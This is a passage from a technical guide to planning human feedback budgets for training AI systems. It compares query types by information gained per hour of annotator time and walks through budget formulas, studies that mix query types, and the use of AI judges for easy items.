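When time estimates are poor, dividing by time favors queries whose time has been underestimated. A system choosing among 1,000 equally informative queries will pick the one with the shortest estimated time, which is likely to take longer than estimated. Estimates based on a few simple features, such as query type and word count, may be safer than separate guesses for each item because they leave less room for extreme errors.

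*Have LLMs Made Active Learning Obsolete?* (2025), a survey of the language-processing community, found that most people who used active learning considered it effective but had trouble estimating how much it reduced costs. The same problem appeared in a survey more than a decade earlier.

### Noisy answers provide less information

The reliability coefficient β can differ between query types, which changes how much information their answers provide. In the newspaper example, the comparison provides 0.47 bits if β is 1 but only 0.04 bits if β is 0.25. With the lower β, the comparison would have to take less than a tenth as long to provide the same information per second.

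In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations provided more information than comparisons when people were very reliable, but less when people were unreliable, even when β was the same for both query types. The researchers explain that a demonstrator chooses from a huge number of possible behaviours, many of which reveal little about the goal, and an unreliable demonstrator will often choose one of these. In a comparison, the system can pick two informative options, so even a careless choice between them may be useful.

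The system therefore needs a separate estimate of β for each query type. In the user study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven participants each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known goals. The researchers used the answers for four goals to estimate β and tested the system on the fifth. Estimating β helped most when the system could choose between comparisons and demonstrations, because it could avoid asking for demonstrations from people who found them difficult.

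This calibration takes time too. Twenty comparisons at 44 seconds each, the average in the assistive-robot study, would take about 15 minutes per person. If someone will give only half an hour of feedback, an estimate from other people may be better.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend using a low estimate of β if the estimate has to be rough. An estimate that is too high makes the system give mistaken answers too much weight. In the newspaper example, a system that assumed a β of 1 would become 88% confident after one comparison, when the true β of 0.25 justifies only 62%. With an estimate that is too low, the system learns more slowly but is less likely to become confident in the wrong conclusion.

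Time pressure can also reduce the information rate, even though the editor gives more answers per hour. If we apply the earlier figures for unhurried and hurried comparisons to the editor, the rate falls from 0.44 bits per minute to 0.17.

### QUIVER

*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) describes a system that helps people with several competing goals choose between designs. At each step, it can ask for a comparison or an "indifference adjustment", or it can evaluate another design. In an indifference adjustment, the person changes one feature of a design until it is as good as another, for example by lowering the price of the worse design. This resembles a counterfactual query, because the person works out what change would alter their judgement.

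QUIVER chooses an adjustment over a comparison when

$$\frac{I_{\text{adjustment}}}{I_{\text{comparison}}} > \frac{c_{\text{adjustment}}}{c_{\text{comparison}}}$$

where c is the cost. Burnat assigned a cost of 1 unit to a comparison, 1.15 to an adjustment and 5 to evaluating a design. The 1.15 comes from an earlier study by Haidinger and colleagues (2025), in which 83 roofing professionals needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments than for comparisons. Nobody gave feedback in the QUIVER experiments themselves. The answers were simulated and the test problems were mathematical benchmarks.

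The 15% figure is still useful because so little timing data exists for counterfactual queries. It probably doesn't apply to text, because changing one number is much simpler than finding the smallest edit that would make a summary acceptable.

On the hardest test problem, QUIVER fell short of the best possible result by an average of 2.82 points over five runs, compared with 3.77–3.90 for the alternatives. This is a 25% improvement, but the runs varied widely (standard deviation 1.4). QUIVER also chose pairs for which its possible models of the person predicted different answers, while the versions limited to one query type chose pairs at random. The improvement may therefore come from asking about better pairs rather than from mixing query types.

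Adjustments made up 35% of QUIVER's questions on harder problems and 13–20% on the easiest ones. QUIVER also used fewer adjustments as their cost rose. On one easy problem, their share fell from 23% when they cost the same as comparisons to 10% when they cost three times as much.

These shares are lower than we might expect. Burnat estimates that an adjustment provides about twice as much information as a comparison. If that were true of every query, the rule would almost always choose adjustments at a cost of 1.15, but QUIVER mostly chose comparisons. The value of an adjustment must vary a lot with what the system already knows, or Burnat's estimate may be too high.

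In another experiment, Burnat represented fatigue by treating each adjustment as more effort than the last. With the smallest increase tested, the effort doubled after 20 adjustments. The system responded by asking fewer questions of both types and evaluating more designs. A developer could use the same method with a fatigue effect measured in a pilot, but the experiment did not account for the possibility that tired people also answer less reliably.

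### INQUIRE

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents a robot-learning system that chooses between demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes/no ratings. The system calculates the expected information from each type in the same way, so it can compare them directly.

When Fitzgerald and colleagues gave every query the same cost, the best query type changed as the system learned. In three of the four simulated tasks, the system asked for a demonstration first and then mostly for comparisons. In the fourth, where demonstrations were unavailable, its first 14–18 queries asked for corrections and the rest for comparisons. When the robot always started from the same position, a second demonstration added little because it would look much like the first.

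The researchers then assigned a different cost to each type, and the system asked for more yes/no ratings. They assumed these costs, and the system divided the information by the logarithm of the cost instead of the cost itself. This greatly reduces the differences:

| Query type | Assumed cost | Cost relative to a yes/no rating | Penalty relative to a yes/no rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
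| Correction | 15 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Comparison | 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes/no rating | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A demonstration that gives twice as much information as a yes/no rating would be chosen under this rule, even though it takes four times as long. The choice can also depend on the units. If the times were in seconds, converting them to milliseconds would reduce the penalty for a demonstration from 1.9 to 1.2. Someone who wants the most information per hour should divide the information by the time itself.

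The assumed costs also conflict with measured times. In one simulated task, a lunar lander, INQUIRE assigns a demonstration twice the cost of a comparison. In the earlier timing study by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, who also worked on INQUIRE, people flew a lander faster than they compared two flights. With those times as costs, the system would probably ask for more demonstrations. A higher cost for demonstrations could still make sense if it represents effort as well as time.

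INQUIRE learned better on average than systems that used one query type or a fixed sequence of types. But the simulated teacher followed fixed rules, and INQUIRE assumed the same reliability for every query type. Ghosal and colleagues' work suggests this assumption could lead to poor choices with real people.

Calculating the best query also takes time. Fitzgerald and colleagues cut some runs short because the computations took so long, and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues avoided recalculating the information for every query type at each step. If a person has to wait for the next question, a developer should add the waiting time to the response time before calculating the rate.

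### Which query type is the most informative?

Larian, Belsare and colleagues found in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards* that comparisons leave the least ambiguity about what a person wants, followed by corrections, demonstrations and then stops. This ranking doesn't measure how much each answer provides, because it assumes that the person has made every possible comparison. With only 100 possible robot movements, that means 4,950 comparisons, which would take about 58 hours at 42 seconds each.

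The order changed when Larian and colleagues simulated a limited number of answers on a small grid, with up to 15 demonstrations or 40 answers of another type. It also depended on what they measured:

| Measure | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity left after every possible answer | Comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, stops |
| Uncertainty left after a limited number of answers | Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, stops |
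| Performance after a limited number of answers | Demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, stops |

Four demonstrations were enough for nearly perfect performance, while 40 comparisons were not. A demonstration could therefore take ten times as long as a comparison and still be the better choice on this task. However, each simulated demonstration showed the best route, which real people may not find.

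The study did not include human time, which could change the order again. Suppose a correction provides twice as much information as a comparison, and a demonstration three times as much. The next table combines these invented values with illustrative times for two tasks. In the robot task, each movement lasts 20 seconds and a correction replaces the second half of it. The summary task uses the earlier times for someone who already knows the newspaper article.

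| Query type | Information (comparison = 1) | Robot task (s) | Information per minute | Summary (s) | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1 | 42 | 1.4 | 52 | 1.2 |
| Correction | 2 | 30 | 4.0 | 43 | 2.8 |
| Demonstration | 3 | 20 | 9.0 | 150 | 1.2 |

Demonstrations are by far the best use of the person's time for the robot task. For the summary, corrections are best, and demonstrations are no better than comparisons. If the person pauses for 30 seconds to think about what to write, demonstrations become the worst of the three.

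The results from Larian and colleagues also show a limit of measuring value in bits. Comparisons reduced uncertainty more than corrections did, but corrections led to better performance. Some information about what a person wants makes no difference to what the system should do. A robot may not need to know exactly how much someone dislikes two bad routes if it already knows that a third is better. Developers can check for this in a pilot by collecting equal hours of each query type, training on each set separately and comparing the results.

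## Setting an oversight budget in hours

A pilot that collects equal hours of each query type also provides the response times for a budget. Turning those times into a plan takes six steps:

1. List the decisions that the feedback must support and how many answers each one needs.
2. Time each candidate query type on a sample of the real material.
3. Estimate the mean time per answer, with a range.
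4. Add time for second opinions, checking, training and breaks.
5. Divide the hours between the query types.
6. Compare the logs with the plan after the first tenth of the work, and revise it.

Listing the decisions first can prevent a lot of unnecessary work. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of its newspaper summariser is better than the old one. If people compare n pairs of summaries, the share who prefer the new version has a margin of error of about 98/√n percentage points (at 95% confidence). A hundred pairs give a margin of about 10 points, which is probably enough if people prefer the new version 65% of the time. If they prefer it only 53% of the time, the team needs more than 1,000 pairs. To decide what to fix first, the team needs markings or justifications instead. There is no such formula for training a reward model, but the team can train on half the answers,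 then on all of them, and see whether the second half helped.

The pilot should include many annotators because their speeds vary widely. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), each annotator judged 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories on six qualities, and the annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers attributed the fastest times to training in rapid literary reading and found no sign of rushing.

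Suppose the logarithms of people's average times have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a fairly slow person takes 65% longer than a typical one. A pilot with five people could then easily give an estimate 35% too low or 55% too high, however many items each person answered. Twenty people would narrow the range to between about 20% too low and 25% too high.

The plan should account for the whole range of an estimated time saving. For example, Gutiérrez and colleagues found a 23% time saving for suggested labels, but the true saving could be as low as 12%. A team with 100 hours of similar labelling might save 23 hours, but it would be safer to commit only 12 of them to other work.

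### The budget formula

The total number of hours is

$$H = F + \frac{1}{3600}\sum_k n_k\,a_k\,t_k\,(1 + c_k)$$

For each query type k, n is the number of items, a is the number of people who answer each item, t is the mean response time in seconds, and c is the checking time as a share of the answering time. F is the fixed set-up time for writing instructions, running the pilot and training people. Dividing the sum by the share of paid time that people spend working accounts for breaks.

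If c is 20%, the team spends one hour checking for every five hours of answering. With two people answering each item, an item takes 2.4 times as long as a single answer. *HelpSteer2* used a heavier process, with a multiple of at least six.

Twenty per cent is rarely enough to check everything, so the choice of what to check matters. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared ways of finding errors in labelled images, including a set of street scenes. Reviewing every detection that did not match the existing labels would catch nearly all the errors but take about 67 reviews per error found. Reviewing only the detections in which the software was most confident would take fewer than four reviews per error found but miss more than half of the errors.

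### What 100 hours buys

Suppose a team has 100 hours for answering and checking, two people answer each item, and checking adds 20% to the answering time. The team wants people to compare long responses like those in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, where a plain comparison took 419 seconds and one with highlights and reasons took 455. Each item then takes 419 × 2 × 1.2 = 1,006 seconds of working time for a plain comparison, or 1,092 seconds with highlights and reasons.

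| | Plain comparisons | Comparisons with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Times as measured | 358 | 330 |
| Answers take 50% longer | 239 | 220 |
| Answers take half as long | 716 | 659 |

Asking for reasons leaves time for 28 fewer items, so each item has to be about 8.6% more useful to make up for it. If the team only wants to know which of two models people prefer, losing 28 items widens the margin of error from 5.2 to 5.4 percentage points. Almost any useful information about what to fix would justify that increase.

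In the summarisation study by Scheurer and colleagues, the reward model gained about 2.7 percentage points of accuracy each time the number of comparisons doubled. If that trend also held for a few hundred items, a rough estimate is that 8.6% more comparisons would add about 0.3 points. Collecting reasons would have to improve the reward model's accuracy by more than that to make up for the lost items.

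The team may not need reasons from both people. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47) but almost none on which exact passages to highlight. They suggest that people left out faults they would have accepted if someone had pointed them out. A second person therefore finds new faults but rarely confirms the first person's highlights. If the second person makes only a plain comparison, 100 hours cover 343 items.

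Collecting two answers per item also produces ties. If each response wins about half the time, a kappa of 0.47 means two people disagree on slightly more than a quarter of items. Asking a third person about the tied items would reduce the number of plain comparisons from 358 to 316.

An error in the time estimate can matter much more than the choice between these two query types. If answers take 50% longer than planned, which is quite possible after a five-person pilot, the team gets 119 fewer comparisons or needs another 50 hours. Such an error affects both query types equally, so reasons would still need to add 8.6%.

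An error in the estimate of how much time reasons add does change the result. If giving reasons added 182.5 seconds per item, as written feedback did in the study by Scheurer and colleagues, 100 hours would cover only 249 items. Each item would need to be 44% more useful than a plain comparison to make up for the extra time.

Suppose the 100 hours also have to cover 5 hours for the instructions and pilot, an hour of training for each of ten annotators, and a ten-minute break every hour for everyone. That leaves 71 hours for answers, enough for 254 plain comparisons or 234 with reasons.

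### Why demonstrations come first

When a team uses more than one query type, the order of the queries affects how much the team learns. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for robots that learn from demonstrations and comparisons. The system starts with a demonstration to get a rough idea of what the person wants, then chooses the comparisons it expects to be most informative.

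If ω is what the person wants, D the demonstrations and q the answers to the comparisons, the total information is

$$I(\omega; D, q) = I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; q \mid D)$$

The first term is the same in either order, because the system doesn't influence what the person demonstrates. The second term depends on which comparisons the system asks for, and the system can choose better ones after seeing the demonstration. For example, if an editor writes a summary of the swimming-pool article that leaves out the costs, the system doesn't need to ask for a comparison to find out whether costs matter.

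Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking for demonstrations before comparisons provides at least as much information as the reverse order. The argument is clearest for a single comparison. For a series, the proof relies on choosing the best question one step at a time working well, which the paper acknowledges has no theoretical guarantee.

In simulations, one demonstration and ten comparisons taught the system as much as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. At 42 seconds each, as in the earlier robot example, those comparisons would take about 7 to 17 minutes, and a demonstration is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. For a simulated robot arm, however, three demonstrations worked less well than one, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations on that task.

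Putting the demonstration first gave slightly but consistently better results than adding it later. Leaving it out was much worse than either.

Fifteen people trained a real robot arm both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They preferred the second method, although some complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the system to prepare each comparison. A budget should include this waiting time, which adds up to about 11 minutes over 15 comparisons.

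### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. If c(Q) is the cost of a query, the system stops when

$$\max_Q\,\big[I(Q) - c(Q)\big] < 0$$

Querying stops when even the best available query would cost more than its expected information is worth. The cost can be measured in the person's time, but the team then has to decide how much information each minute should provide.

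Suppose each question must provide at least 0.3 bits per minute of the editor's time. For an editor who knows the newspaper article, a comparison takes 52 seconds, so it must provide at least 0.26 bits. In the earlier example, the first comparison provided an expected 0.47 bits and the second 0.21. The system would ask the first and then stop, unless it found a better question. For an editor who still has to read the article, even the first comparison would have to provide 1.5 bits, so the system would not ask it.

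Both results depend on assumptions about people. The better an option is, the more likely the person must be to choose it, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer must also be independent of the ones before it, which isn't true when annotators get tired. Finally, the person's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle. Nobody has a complete list of the features that make a summary good.

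The stopping rule can also end the questioning too early. Its proof adds up the value of a fixed list of future questions, but a real system can choose each question after seeing the last answer. A slow question may be worth asking because its answer shows which quick question to ask next, even if neither seems worthwhile alone. Tests of the rule used simulated people and mainly a cost based on how easy a question was to interpret, so it is still uncertain how well the rule saves human hours.

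### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) tested different splits of training data between demonstrations and comparisons in more than 1,000 language model training runs. The runs used up to 20,000 examples, and the four tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics.

Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than about 1,000 examples, but with more examples, the best mixture usually contained a larger share of comparisons. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

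Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially for mathematics. The untrained models often answered without showing any steps, and comparisons alone did not teach them the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before using comparisons improved results on analytical tests by 15–20%.

These results are based on equal costs for a demonstration and a comparison. The researchers then varied the cost of a demonstration from ten times that of a comparison to one-fifth of it. At most of these cost ratios, the best plan was still to spend some of the budget on demonstrations first and then a larger share on comparisons. They cite prices for human work of $0.50–1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, but these come from different projects.

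A team can use the formula to convert such a plan into hours. In the study by Scheurer and colleagues, writing a summary took 195.5 seconds and comparing two took 61.5 seconds, a ratio of 3.2. If one person writes each demonstration, two people make each comparison, and checking adds 20% to both, a demonstration takes 235 seconds and a comparison takes 148. The ratio falls to 1.6 because the second person doubles the time for a comparison. If the team spends 10 of its 100 hours on demonstrations and 90 on comparisons, it would get about 153 demonstrations and 2,195 comparisons.

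The 358 comparisons of long responses, by contrast, fall in the range where demonstrations alone did best. But Raghavendra and colleagues started from models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. A team that starts with an ordinary chatbot model probably needs fewer demonstrations. The experiments also used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and some of the training examples came from AI models.

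### Giving the easy items to a model judge

A team can also save hours by having an AI model judge the easy items and people judge the hard ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this by judging whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. Their AI judge rated each sentence 50 times, and they used the share of ratings that agreed as its confidence. People rated the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

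| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People only (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| AI judge only | 87.7% |
| AI judge, with people on the 280 least certain | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence found by the AI | 91.3% |

The combination worked because people were better than the judge on the uncertain sentences (71.3% correct compared with 60.5%), although they were worse overall.

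The 280 sentences were 15% of the items but would probably take about 25% of the hours needed to rate the full set. People completed 25.2 ratings an hour on the full set, but only 14 to 15 an hour in later rounds that covered sentences with confidence of 75% or lower. At those speeds, rating every sentence once takes 76 hours and rating the 280 takes about 19.

Reading AI assistance may also explain some of the slowdown, since most people in those later rounds had it. In a third round, people were more accurate but completed only 13 ratings an hour, so they may have been working more carefully. The AI's evidence no longer helped in that round, and showing its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A team should therefore test the division of work again as its annotators gain experience.

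*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) needed even less human input. A language model labelled pairs of responses, and a reward model learned from the labels. A label was probably wrong if the reward model's scores contradicted it. The system reversed the labels with the strongest contradictions, used human answers for the next strongest, and trained the reward model again. With human answers for 6–7% of the data, the resulting models did slightly better than models trained entirely on human labels.

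That share is measured in labels, and the hard pairs may take longer than average to label. If they took 31% longer, 7% of the labels would take about 9% of the hours. Even if they took three times as long, the team would still save 79% of the time.

In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, a study of hate speech, Davidson (2025) asked 1,854 people which of two social media posts was more likely to break a policy. They took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, because the slur no longer helped them to choose. AI models also wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning about these pairs. The length of this reasoning correlated strongly with people's average times for each type of pair (0.85 to 0.93), but only weakly with their times for individual decisions (0.15 to 0.19). A team could therefore use reasoning length to predict which categories of query will take longest,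 but not how long a particular answer will take.

Using a better model for hard items does not always remove the need for people. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that chooses whether a standard model, a reasoning model or a person labels each item of online shopping data. It sent 21.7% of items to people, and the two models were only 34–40% accurate on those items. Even a perfect choice between the two models for every item would have reached only 79.1% accuracy.

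### Why the remaining items take longer

Any policy that removes easy items raises the average time people spend on each remaining item. Suppose 80% of the long comparisons are easy and take 360 seconds, while 20% are hard and take 655. The average is 419 seconds, as before. If a model judges the easy ones, the average for people rises to 655 seconds.

| | People judge everything | People judge only the hard items |
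|---|---|---|
| Mean seconds per answer | 419 | 655 |
| Items people can judge in 100 hours | 358 | 229 |
| Total items covered | 358 | 1,145 |

The policy covers 3.2 times as many items. A planner who assumed it removed 80% of the work would expect five times as many. A planner who kept using 419 seconds per item would promise 358 hard items but deliver only 229. People are more likely to disagree about hard items, so the team may need a third answer more often. A day of only hard items may also be more tiring.

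People still need to check a sample of the easy items, or nobody will notice if the judge gets worse. Checking 5% of the 916 easy items would take 11 hours in this example. If people agreed with the judge on all 46, its true error rate on easy items could still be as high as 6%.

The team can also use human answers to improve the judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a language model labels each new pair using up to eight already labelled pairs as examples. As judges improve, people will probably see fewer but harder items, so the team has to keep updating its time estimate.

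### How a budget goes wrong

| Mistake | What happens | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning from medians | Hours run out before the items do | The median matches the plan but the mean is well above it |
| Borrowing times from shorter material | Nearly every answer takes longer than planned | Seconds per word match the plan, but seconds per answer do not |
| Ignoring fatigue | Answers get slower or less careful late in a session | Accuracy on known items falls with time worked, or runs of identical answers get longer |
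| Rewarding speed | More answers per hour, but worse ones | Times and accuracy fall together from the day the incentive starts, and hard items stop taking longer than easy ones |

Budgeting from the median can cause a large error even for short tasks. In *ACAT* (2026), two people labelled opinions in restaurant reviews, taking a median of 31.6 seconds per review and a mean of 37.8. A budget based on the median would run out with about 16% of the reviews still to do. The times from CH-Wang and colleagues may also be too low for budgeting, since they leave out unusually slow answers.

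If a team has to borrow a time estimate, it should at least adjust it for item length. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites an average human labelling speed of 260 tokens a minute. At that speed, a 200-token item takes 46 seconds, while a 1,911-token item, the average length in the paper's harder test set, takes more than 7 minutes.

Reusing the time ratio between two query types from another task is also risky. Comparisons took less than half as long as ratings when people judged artworks, but nearly as long as ratings for the captions in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*.

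Because response times alone can't separate fatigue from practice, the team should spread items with known answers evenly through each session.

Time spent on hard items is a useful check on incentives. In *PhyGround* (2026), where people scored AI-generated videos on how well they followed the laws of physics, annotators spent longest on the videos that caused the most disagreement and did not tend to skip them. The researchers also looked for annotators who gave the same score on every question and removed the clear cases. Skipping text is a less reliable warning sign. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators read about the same share of the words whether they agreed with each other (58%) or disagreed (57%).

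The team can use the first 10 hours to revise its plan. At 1,006 seconds per item, it should complete about 36 plain comparisons in that time. If it completes 24, each item is taking 1,500 seconds, and at that rate it will complete about 216 more in the remaining 90 hours. The team can then reduce the target, find more hours or drop the second opinion on clear cases. It should also count the time spent on unfinished items and allow for some improvement with practice.

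### One query type or several

Using a single query type makes a project easier to run because the team writes one set of instructions, trains people once and builds one interface. Auditing is easier too, because everyone's times and agreement are on the same scale, and a sudden change can't come from a different mix of queries. The team can still choose its questions carefully. Melikidze and colleagues did this with only comparisons and cut the data needed to as little as one-sixth, although an AI judge gave the answers.

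However, a single query type may be a slow way to learn some things. Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that comparisons and ratings are easy to give but each provides little information, so a robot may need many more of them than demonstrations. He also describes a method that learns from spoken-style comments, such as a request for larger slices. This was almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons, partly because people had to watch only one movement instead of two.

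When the budget is small, set-up time often determines whether a second query type is worth adding. If adding one takes six hours of instructions, piloting and training, a team with 100 hours has 94 left, and the model has to learn at least 6.4% more per hour from the mixture than from a single type to break even. With 1,000 hours, it has to learn only 0.6% more.
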